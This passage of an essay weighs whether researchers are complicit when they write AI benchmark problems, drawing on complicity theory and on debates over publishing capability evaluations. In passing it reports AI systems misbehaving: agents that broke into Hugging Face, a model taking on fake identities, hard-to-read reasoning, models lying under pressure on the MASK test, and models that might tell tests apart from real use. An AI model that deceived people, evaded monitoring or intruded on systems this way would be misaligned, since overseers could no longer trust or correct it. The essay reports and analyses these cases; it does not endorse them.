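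Suppose the nonprofit never told Nora who was paying. Nobody can intentionally join a plan they haven't heard of, so Kutz's principle would not make her accountable for what the developer does. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil* defines material cooperation as free and knowing help, so by that definition she isn't cooperating. Lepora and Goodin would still blame her a little if she could and should have found out. Polak seems to take a similar view, since accusing people of lacking wisdom implies that they failed to see what they should have seen. If Nora later learns about the sponsor and can still withdraw her problems, she can no longer plead ignorance for leaving them in.

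Now suppose that Nora knows about the sponsor, but an independent evaluator runs the test without showing the developer the questions or answers. The developer can't train on her problems, but it can still advertise the score. Her contribution is smaller and more remote, so Lepora and Goodin would blame her less, and a Catholic moralist would accept a weaker reason for it. On Kutz's view, she is still accountable for the developer's project if she intentionally took part in it, however little her problems added.

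The contract that comes with a fee matters more than the fee itself. Money is not among Lepora and Goodin's four factors, and for a Catholic moralist it can even count in Nora's favour, because a mathematician who can't pay her rent has a better reason to accept than one who wants a holiday. The National Catholic Bioethics Center considers a hospital chief executive who, to improve profits, makes a deal that includes providing rooms where the non-Catholic partner will perform sterilisations. It calls this implicit formal cooperation. If Nora signed a contract that provided for training on her problems, similar reasoning might make her cooperation formal, and then no benefit could justify it. The contract would also make it easier to say, with Kutz, that she had joined the developer's project.

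In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a villain who asks criminals to donate to a fund for hiring an assassin. Hundreds of them give far more than she needs, so no single donation makes a difference. He argues that each donor is still liable for the murder because the villain promised to use the money for it and so acts on the donors' behalf. When a developer pays Nora, she acts on the developer's behalf, so this theory may make the developer liable for her work, but it doesn't make her liable for the developer's.

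If, as a last change, Nora wants the developer to succeed, she is more blameworthy under all three theories, and Catholic moralists would call her cooperation formal and forbid it outright. Enthusiasts therefore receive the most blame. But they may honestly believe that the developer is doing good, which makes them less responsible for contributing to a wrong, and an objector who contributes can't offer that excuse.

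The table also shows a weakness in the formula. It adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness, so Nora would get the same 2 points for wanting a trivial wrong to succeed as for wanting a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the formula would have to make S depend on what the purpose is.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Nora might also say that if she had refused, another mathematician would have written three equally good problems. This is an appeal to replaceability. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a decision's consequences are the difference between what happens if someone makes it and what would have happened otherwise.

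Let v be the harm that Nora's problems do, w the harm that a replacement's problems would do, and p the chance that someone replaces her. By contributing, she adds v − pw to the total harm. If a replacement is 90% likely and would write equally useful problems, she adds only 0.1v. If the replacement's problems would be half as useful to the developer, she adds 0.55v. Todd warns that this is still too simple, because whoever writes the three problems gives up some other work, which someone else may take over, and so on.

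Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes someone whose replacement would do more harm than he would. George has finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, and the strain on his family is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that the research will continue anyway, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. If George would do harm v, and the other person would do 1.5 times as much and is 90% likely to get the job if George declines, George reduces the expected harm by 0.35v by accepting.

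Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, so they should tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, appealing to the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. People also build their lives around commitments. Williams argues that it would be an attack on George's integrity to require him to abandon his whenever someone else's plans made that the most useful thing to do, because he would become a mere channel for other people's projects.

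Williams's argument supports an objector who wants to refuse even though someone else will step in. It gives less support to Polak's charge against those who contribute, because it applies to convictions that people take seriously "at the deepest level", and plenty of mathematicians have no such convictions about AI. George would also be spending his working life on weapons research, whereas Nora gives up a few evenings.

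The philosopher Jonathan Glover is more sympathetic to utilitarian reasoning, but he still rejects many uses of the excuse. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) separates the claim that an act makes only a tiny difference from the claim that it makes none. Against the first claim, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. On their next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of 100 bowls of 100 beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. By the same principle, Nora is responsible for a hundredth of the harm the benchmark does, even if nobody could detect the effect of her three problems.

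Glover treats elections differently because they have a sharp cut-off. A vote that doesn't change who wins has no direct effect on the result. A benchmark could have a cut-off too, for instance if the sponsor would reject any set of fewer than 300 problems. Nora's three problems would then be essential if the organisers had exactly 300 including hers, but would make no difference if they had 350.

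The claim that someone else would contribute anyway is harder to answer. People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, points out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every mathematician refused, there would be no benchmark. But Nora is deciding whether to contribute when a replacement is waiting, and if everyone in that position contributed, the benchmark would be much the same as if they had all let their replacements contribute.

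Glover therefore looks at side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can do more useful work, which whoever takes the job instead might not have done. Refusing on principle can make the research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep deceiving people, and may find it hard to keep the deceit out of the rest of their life. Nora would face the same problem if she deliberately wrote poor questions to limit the damage.

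These side effects don't always settle whether a researcher should refuse. Glover observes that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, but that most people attract much less attention. Williams likewise doubts that George is prominent enough to set a precedent. A famous mathematician thus has a stronger reason to refuse than an unknown graduate student, although the student may have more to lose.

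Glover and Williams both allow that an act may make no difference to the outcome. Julia Nefsky argues that such an act can still help bring the outcome about. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Clinton supporter who is almost certain that her vote won't change the result, yet thinks of it as real progress towards a Clinton victory. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important. In a 2017 paper, she argues that an act is not superfluous if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

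Applied to a harmful project, Nefsky's theory implies that Nora helps if the organisers might still run short of problems when she sends hers in. If they already have 400 good problems for 300 places, her contribution is superfluous. Replaceability therefore still matters, but the verdict depends on whether a shortage was a real possibility at the time, not on whether Nora's problems turned out to be decisive. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the theory gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, Nefsky has not identified it.

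Replaceability excuses only effects that would have happened anyway, not a bad purpose. A hired killer who wants the victim dead can't defend himself by pointing out that other killers were available. If Kutz is right, replaceability also doesn't excuse someone who has intentionally joined a wrongful project. And it weakens the case for contributing as much as the case against. If someone else would have written equally good problems, Nora can't take much credit for informing the public with hers.

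The excuse that someone else would contribute anyway depends on a replacement being available. Many people could write questions for a school arithmetic benchmark, but a specialist in a narrow field may be hard to replace, especially if colleagues have already refused.

### Doubt about the wrong

So far the example has assumed that the developer is doing something wrong, which many researchers would deny. If they are right, Nora has nothing to be complicit in. The badness in Lepora and Goodin's formula falls to zero, and a Catholic moralist would find no bad will or bad action to object to. Theories of complicity can't resolve this disagreement, because they start by assuming that someone has done wrong.

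Objectors who fear a catastrophe can reply that it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people even if no disaster follows. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. But airlines and builders also expose people to risk, so the objector has to show that the developer's risk is unreasonable. An objector who is unsure of this could reduce the blame in proportion. If Nora thought there was only a 20% chance that the developer's project was wrong, she might multiply its badness by 0.2, which would cut her blame from 0.10 to 0.02. Even a small chance of complicity could be a strong reason to refuse, because the badness of the wrong may be far greater than 10.

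Objectors who care about jobs, power or the environment don't need a prediction, since they think the harm is already happening. Their difficulty is with step 2 of the argument, because contributing three mathematics problems barely increases a data centre's water use. The link is much closer for a translator who writes test questions for a system that a company plans to use in place of translators.

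The disagreement also affects whom one can criticise. If Nora contributes without a good reason, she acts against her own convictions, whether or not they are correct. A colleague who has concluded after careful thought that the developer does more good than harm does not act against her convictions by contributing. Polak, who believes that AI has no net benefit, can tell this colleague that she is mistaken, but would first have to show that the developer is doing wrong before calling her complicit.

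### Papers, lectures and subscriptions

Mathematicians help AI developers in ordinary ways, such as publishing papers that developers use as training data, teaching students who go on to work for AI companies, and paying for AI subscriptions. If writing three benchmark problems is wrong, perhaps these activities are wrong too.

Catholic writers have long discussed similar worries. Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Avoiding Cooperation with Evil* asks whether a postman may deliver pornographic magazines, and whether people may pay taxes that partly fund experiments on embryos. The magazine America warns that if just knowing about a wrong counted as formal cooperation, we could no longer distinguish between kinds of cooperation. Catholic Answers' *Explaining Ratzinger's Proportionate Reasons* quotes Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, as saying that Catholics cooperate formally in evil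 if they vote for a candidate because the candidate supports abortion. If they vote for the candidate for other reasons, he says, their cooperation is remote and material, and proportionate reasons can justify it.

Papers and lectures are easy to defend in these terms. Mathematicians write papers mainly for each other, and many of the students they lecture never work for an AI company. But a benchmark problem has few uses apart from testing or training AI models, so it is reasonable to think a mathematician needs a better reason to write a benchmark problem than to publish a theorem, even though a developer might learn more from the theorem.

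A subscription is harder to distinguish from Nora's contribution. A subscriber who pays $20 a month gives a developer $240 a year. Nora's three problems would be worth between $600 and $6,000 at the prices Barber and Denain found for most training tasks. Someone who subscribes for a few years may therefore give the developer as much as Nora did, although the developer has to spend some of the money on running the model. The subscriber can reply that she gets a useful tool in return, but if she condemns Nora, she should probably consider cancelling.

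Under Kutz's principle, most subscribers would not be complicit, because buying a product is not the same as joining the company's project. The principle also has trouble with harms that nobody organises. In Levine's example, everyone drives too fast on the Washington Beltway and at least one person dies there each day, yet the average driver makes the road no more dangerous. It is unclear whether these drivers take part in anything together. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, thinks Kutz's principle is a good start but should be wider. A wider principle would cover more cases of shared harm, but it would also leave fewer people who aren't complicit.

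Lepora and Goodin avoid this problem by treating blame as a matter of degree and as pro tanto, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, most people are slightly complicit in many wrongs but don't have to give up every act that contributes to one. The view is sensible, but it weakens the argument that objectors must refuse to contribute. If a modest benefit can justify a subscription, a modest benefit might also justify contributing three problems out of 300.

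### Clean hands at other people's expense

Refusing to contribute can also harm others. Glover names the Solzhenitsyn principle after a line in Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with my help. He objects that people who follow this principle may keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. He cites a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion, and an angel tries to pull her out with it. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back in.

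Williams had already considered a version of this charge. In another of his examples, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one. If Jim refused, a critic might call it self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams answers that this treats Jim's horror as just an unpleasant feeling, when for Jim it expresses the thought that killing the man would be wrong. Glover replies that people can examine such feelings and set some aside without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and has good reason to ignore the guilt.

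Williams thinks George should not take the job, but he supposes that Jim probably should shoot. He suggests that it may matter whether the people at risk are present, as they are for Jim, or are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Nora's situation is more like George's, because no identifiable person suffers if she declines to write three mathematics problems.

A virologist who could help find out whether a new model makes it easier to produce a pathogen has more reason to worry that refusing would spare her from complicity but leave other people at risk. The victims are still hypothetical, but there could be a great many of them. Catholic moralists could accept protecting them as a proportionate reason to contribute, provided she doesn't share the developer's purpose. She would still have to ask whether anyone would act on the results, and whether the same test could go ahead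 without giving the developer the questions and answers. If the developer insists on having them and the results will stay secret, she has a much weaker reason to take part.

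## The case for contributing so that the public and governments know what AI can do

Many people who fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe still want researchers to measure what it can do. They accept that good tests may help developers, and some expect the tests to speed up the development of dangerous systems. But they think it would be worse if only the companies knew how capable their models were.

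A researcher who contributes to reduce the risk, unlike one who refuses, needs some reason to think that people will learn from the results and act on them, and that this matters more than what the developer gains.

### How a test could make people safer

Developers may underestimate their own models. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control, argued in 2023 that this is one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail. For example, a company might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the model's good behaviour in tests. A company that doesn't realise what a thief could do with its model will also spend too little on preventing theft.

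Some rules for AI developers also cannot work without accurate tests of what a model can do. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to do something specific, such as pause training or tighten security, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals issued in early 2025 by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that people with very different forecasts can support such a rule. Someone who expects AI to stall can accept it because, on that forecast, it will never take effect.

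Better tests might also settle some of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Coefficient Giving's earlier call for benchmarks, published in November 2023 when it was called Open Philanthropy, describes a problem with the existing ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, worried and sceptical experts made much the same predictions about scores on standard tests such as MMLU, yet disagreed about the danger, so the scores gave neither side a reason to change its mind. The funder therefore wanted tasks whose results would surprise one side or the other. An extreme example was DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. If models did well on tasks like this, sceptics should become more worried, and if they did badly, the worried experts should relax for now. A contributor who fears AI has to accept that the results may be evidence against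 that fear.

Benchmarks may not be able to settle some disputes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A rise from 20% to 30% on a benchmark may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. Scores can show that a model now does something it couldn't do before, but they are much weaker evidence about whether overall progress is speeding up.

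People outside the companies have the most to learn from public results. Employees use unreleased models every day and run their own tests, while legislators, journalists and most academics see only the finished products. For this reason, Christiano expected public results to change outsiders' views more than insiders'. Anthropic acknowledges the gap in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which begins from the observation that the world can't see what is going on inside these labs.

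### Christiano's estimate

Christiano wrote his 2023 argument at the request of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. The team tested agents, which are language models connected to tools and to a program that carries out the actions they choose, and had to decide how much to publish. Christiano favoured publishing the tasks, the results, descriptions of what the agents did well or badly, and even some details of how the agents were built, where these were hard to separate from the results.

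Christiano granted that this could speed up AI, but he thought slower progress later would offset part of the speedup. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and very little on agents. If that continued, easy improvements to agents would accumulate, and a later burst of investment would lead to them all being made at once. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

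He also thought an extra day would be worth more once AI systems are powerful, because safety researchers could then study the dangerous behaviour itself instead of guessing at it, and governments would take more notice. He guessed that such a day would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and perhaps far more.

Speeding up AI by one day loses a present day but returns a fraction r of a day later. If a later day is worth v present days, the net value of the speedup is −1 + rv present days.

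| Part of a day returned (r) | Value of a later day (v) | Sum | Net value in present days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 + 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −1 + 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −1 + 1.8 | +0.8 |

On Christiano's central guesses, the acceleration does no harm on balance, but changing only his estimate of how much time comes back could make it clearly harmful or clearly beneficial. The break-even point is r = 1/v, so if a later day were worth four present days, getting back a quarter of a day for each day of acceleration would be enough. Christiano also allowed that r could be negative, because early progress might speed up later progress. If r were −0.2, we would lose 1.4 days for each day of acceleration.

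This sum leaves out the benefit of people knowing more. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. As "a wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information at 5 to 10 times the cost of acceleration. This doesn't fit perfectly with the sum above, since the ratio would be meaningless if the cost were exactly zero. But it makes sense if the cost is the mild harm that Christiano thought extra investment in AI did in general. The ratio also leaves some room for error. If the benefits were half as large as he thought and the costs twice as large, it would fall to between 1.25 and 2.5, which still favours sharing. If the benefits were half as large and the costs four times as large, it would fall to between about 0.6 and 1.25, and the answer would be unclear.

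Christiano thought the downside was small for several reasons. The people most eager to build AI were already spending so much that more enthusiasm would add little. Progress also depended on chips, money and trained staff, so no single influence could have a huge effect. And he thought recent gains had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers could build without knowing exactly what the previous ones could do.

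Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed another part of the argument, Christiano's view that agents were a fairly safe form of AI because they worked in steps that people could read. Habryka expected developers to train agents on whole tasks and reward them for results, which would make the agents much harder to audit. He still thought that sharing information about what models could do was good overall.

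Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the top score on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models. The team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. A task writer could ask a benchmark's organisers to do the same, though the results would then be less useful for finding out which company's model is the most dangerous.

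### Asking the field first

Open Philanthropy had to make a similar decision a few months later. Ajeya Cotra, who was preparing its call for benchmarks, expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. She worried about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several funders who could each act alone in effect decides for everyone. If ten funders can each launch a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One remedy is to find out what other informed people think and hold back if most of them object.

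In September 2023 Cotra therefore wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. She asked whether running the call would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else the money and effort could achieve. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were in favour, with 11 choosing "positive" and 14 "lean positive". Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Their first reactions were more mixed, as 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn.

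Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. How Cotra chose the 47 matters more than the missing replies. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, employees of AI companies and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. But all of them belonged to one field, whose members may share the same mistakes. She did not set out to ask people whose main objection to AI concerns jobs, power or the environment. She also told the recipients her own opinion before asking for theirs. She is married to Christiano, so her opinion was less independent of his argument than a stranger's would be. The marriage also meant that the evaluation team at Christiano's organisation could not apply for the money.

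The question was also about funding research, so a yes doesn't settle whether a chemist should write questions for a test that a developer will own. Some respondents qualified their answers in ways that would matter to the chemist. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests for dangerous abilities than about tests of general usefulness. Habryka leaned positive, but said he would oppose spending $5 million to train a leading model on a large variety of games. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about the company's plans, answered "positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

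Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give people a false sense of security, because they might fail to measure what matters. Even if they did measure it, he knew of no workable plan for what to do next. He expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He would therefore have preferred work on firm limits to start immediately. Evaluations could help set those limits and check that companies obeyed them, but he didn't expect people to use evaluations that way.

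Open Philanthropy went ahead and granted $25 million before closing its call for proposals in July 2024. It wanted tests of AI agents on realistic, consequential tasks, the hardest of which would take a human professional at least a few hours. Ten or twenty tasks could be enough, far fewer than the 1,000 examples Wei wanted for guiding research, and a single attempt could cost thousands of dollars. Such a small, expensive test is therefore better suited to informing outsiders than to guiding a developer's daily work, although a developer could still learn from the failures it revealed.

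### Who learns the most?

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI safety, started an online discussion by asking why anyone regards benchmarks of programming and research ability as safety work. He could see their value to a company that wants its AI to do machine-learning research, because they show where the model needs to improve, but he couldn't see who else would use them. He wondered whether they were meant to help police decide when to raid a data centre. He did see the point of testing whether AI can help with biological weapons, since companies can use those tests to make their products safer.

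One participant replied that most policymakers don't expect AI to be very important, but would want to regulate it heavily if they did. They might therefore accept a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain score. People who had correctly predicted the score would also gain credibility. The same participant suggested asking political staff which hypothetical result would change their minds. Someone else doubted that the staff could say in advance, and thought many tests were really aimed at persuading people in the technology industry.

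Others replied that developers already have their own benchmarks, so a public one mostly helps everyone else. This is plausible for ordinary programming, which companies test constantly, but less so for specialised subjects where a company lacks the experts to write good questions. One participant noted that a test designed to convince doubters that AI is powerful will also convince investors. If the doubters decide on funding rather than laws, the result may lead to more AI development.

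A related argument arose over AI Village, a public project in which AI agents attempt open-ended tasks while anyone can watch. A critic said that capability tests probably do more harm than good unless their makers actively prevent AI companies from getting direct access to them. A defender replied that humanity outside the companies has to "wake up" before it is too late, and that this was worth giving some extra help to the people building AI. The defender also asked whether critics would want companies to stop telling the public how capable their models are and, if not, why they objected to outsiders finding out.

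The critic answered that publishing a result differs from supplying the test that produced it. A result tells a company that its model failed a task, but an automated test lets the company try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise the score. Contributors could therefore get most of the public benefit at less risk by publishing the results and a few examples while an independent group keeps the tasks and the grader. The company would still learn about the weakness, but would have to build its own test to work on it.

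In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February, Guthmann (2026) reopened the question of whether the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits Guthmann listed included better forecasts, support for international treaties and knowing which defences to build. Michael Dickens replied that people with power ignore alarming results. He said Anthropic and OpenAI had recently found that their latest models might have crossed thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, and had released them anyway. He also guessed that politicians care more about something obvious, such as a model writing good code, than about a benchmark score.

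Nick Laing thought benchmarking was probably harmful overall because it gives companies a target to race towards, helps them measure progress and attracts investment. He thought it could be worthwhile only if it led to a slowdown or a change in policy. He expected alarm to come from a visible leap in ability or an accident affecting the public, never from a test result. Guthmann had conceded part of this by saying it was unclear whether a number could create much political pressure.

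### What happened to the assumptions

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals focused more narrowly on dangerous abilities and offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming, and wanted tasks that would take the best human experts days. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, so that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm. It asked for advice on how to keep developers from treating dangerous abilities as targets.

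The narrower focus addresses some of Laing's worry about racing, but it helps less with AI's ability to do AI research, where the worry matters most. This was one of the abilities the funder most wanted to test, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it. A hard test could give the public warning that AI was about to speed up its own development, and could also help a company reach that point.

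A critic of Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which announced the call, objected that evaluations support company safety frameworks that amount to "safety-washing". The funder's representative replied that the companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't decide in the long term which models are released. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later published a *Request for Proposals* for work on forecasting and reasoning. It again considered whether its money might encourage "benchmark-climbing", and again judged that the benefits probably outweighed this risk.

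Christiano's guess that training agents on whole tasks would add little to their performance has fared worst. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup came around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and likewise credited reasoning models. Christiano was right that thinking in steps would become more valuable, but Habryka was closer to the truth about training.

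Models' reasoning steps have also become harder to read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told US senators in September 2026 that researchers had found an OpenAI model reasoning partly in something other than English, which people could not fully understand. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution.

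Nobody can check directly whether later progress slowed by half a day, because that would require comparing the present with a world in which researchers had published less in 2023. No slowdown is visible, though. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Progress might have been even faster without the earlier work on agents, but an objector would be unwise to rely on that. Christiano's guess that later days would be worth more looks better supported, since politicians and companies now discuss limits that few of them took seriously in 2023.

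*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI scientist's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies can calculate it without questions from outside specialists, but it doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards, including much of its skill at science and programming. Tests of what the finished model can do would still be necessary.

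Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. As test tasks get harder, fewer people can write or grade them, so each expert's decision to help or refuse matters more.

### What officials did with the results

By early 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes had used two benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology. People who contributed to them therefore gave officials information they would otherwise have had to gather some other way, though this doesn't show whether the tests restrained the companies.

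Legislators have been slower to respond. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, complained in early September that politicians were preoccupied with other matters, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had found an Anthropic model adopting several fake identities. That fits Dickens's prediction well. By then OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and this second incident did get senators' attention. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for colleagues, and Cotra was one of the three speakers. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, describes her as the independent researcher who had investigated the breach.

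METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at a public hearing on 30 September that about 1,200 AI agents had shared a message board and about 700 had helped compromise Hugging Face. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) argues that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Kokotajlo also testified, and his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* gives about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

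Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) includes a test score. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The senators whom Liu quotes discuss who should pay when agents cause damage and whether a slowdown would let China take the lead, but none mentions a score. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the chairman, Josh Hawley, used the hearing to call for new regulation and promote a forthcoming liability bill. Laing had expected this kind of event to raise the alarm. Christiano had allowed for it too, since he expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important influence on policy unless a major incident came first.

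Laing's claim that no test result would ever cause alarm was nevertheless too strong. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced plans for terrorist attacks in the United States. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the investigation. She cited the findings when she promised that one of her first hearings as a committee chair in January would be about AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it, and Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models.

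A hearing is much less than a law, but Hassan responded to an evaluation before any such attack had taken place, as Christiano and Cotra hoped evaluations would allow. Voters could also understand the result without knowing what a benchmark is, as Dickens would have predicted. The investigators consulted experts to check the plans' accuracy and found mistakes in some of the plans. An objector with the right knowledge could do such checking for a public body without writing a reusable set of graded tasks for developers.

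## The case for contributing in order to change what is built

Developers also read public test results, and some researchers write tests mainly for developers. They reason that companies improve what they measure, so people who dislike the current direction of AI should write the tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers. *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks a "useful lever" for researchers who know how to make difficult social and cultural concepts measurable.

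People can make this argument without approving of the companies, as long as they think that developers will keep building AI for now and that a good test can change what they build.

### From a published weakness to a company's target

MASK, a test of honesty from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, shows how an outsider's measure can become a company's target.

1. Researchers choose a weakness and define it precisely enough to score. A model that repeats a common mistake is inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates this from dishonesty, in which a model under pressure contradicts what it says when nobody is pressing it.
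2. They publish the tasks and the results. MASK has 1,000 public scenarios. Larger models turned out to be more accurate but no more honest, so developers could not expect the problem to disappear as their models grew.
3. Somebody inside a company decides that the score matters, perhaps because customers ask about it or because a safety policy needs a number.
4. A team changes the model and runs the test again. MASK's creators tried this themselves. According to their summary of *The MASK Benchmark*, telling models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and adjusting their internal activity improved it by about 14% in some cases.
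5. The company reports a better score, and rivals who don't want to look worse start working on the same weakness.

MASK reached the third step at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, within about five months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers the risk of losing control of a model, and the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it as requiring a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK before a model is released. Outsiders had supplied the benchmark, but xAI chose this threshold, which a model that lied in 49% of the scenarios would have met. The post also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. xAI issued a new framework in June 2026, so the threshold may no longer apply.

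### What critics would like developers to measure

Some humanities scholars want developers to take culture more seriously. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers usually treat culture as a nationality, region, language or religion. In the humanities, the word also covers the works that people make. One of their examples is *Constab Ballads* (1912), a book of poems by the Jamaican-American writer Claude McKay. Interpreting it requires reading a historical Jamaican dialect and knowing Caribbean history, American literature and Black studies, and a multiple-choice quiz on Jamaican customs would test almost none of this.

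Klein and her co-authors want humanities research to have "a direct impact on the development of generative AI", but they mention benchmarks only in passing. They put more weight on better descriptions of training data and on small models that developers build with specialists.

Kommers and colleagues argue directly for benchmarks that follow a conversation over several exchanges, include the people who use the model, and take account of the cultural setting. They draw on hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, which holds that meaning depends on context and that several conflicting interpretations can be valid, so whether a model has interpreted a poem correctly is often the wrong question. In one study they cite, researchers looked for human-like behaviour in chatbots, such as validating a user's emotions in a way that builds a relationship. Users came to see the chatbot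 as social only after several turns, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed this change.

Tests like these are harder to turn into targets. A panel of human readers can't judge thousands of answers overnight each time a team changes its model. If readers from two communities disagree about an answer, the developer also has to decide whose judgement counts. A company could train a second model to imitate the readers, but this might bring back the single standard that the scholars wanted to avoid.

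Other critics want tests tied to particular uses. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, says the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks. She points out that researchers test whether a drug is safe for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, not whether it is safe in general. By analogy, a test of a chatbot for tenants facing eviction might check whether it gives the right deadline for the tenant's city, and whether a frightened tenant can follow the advice.

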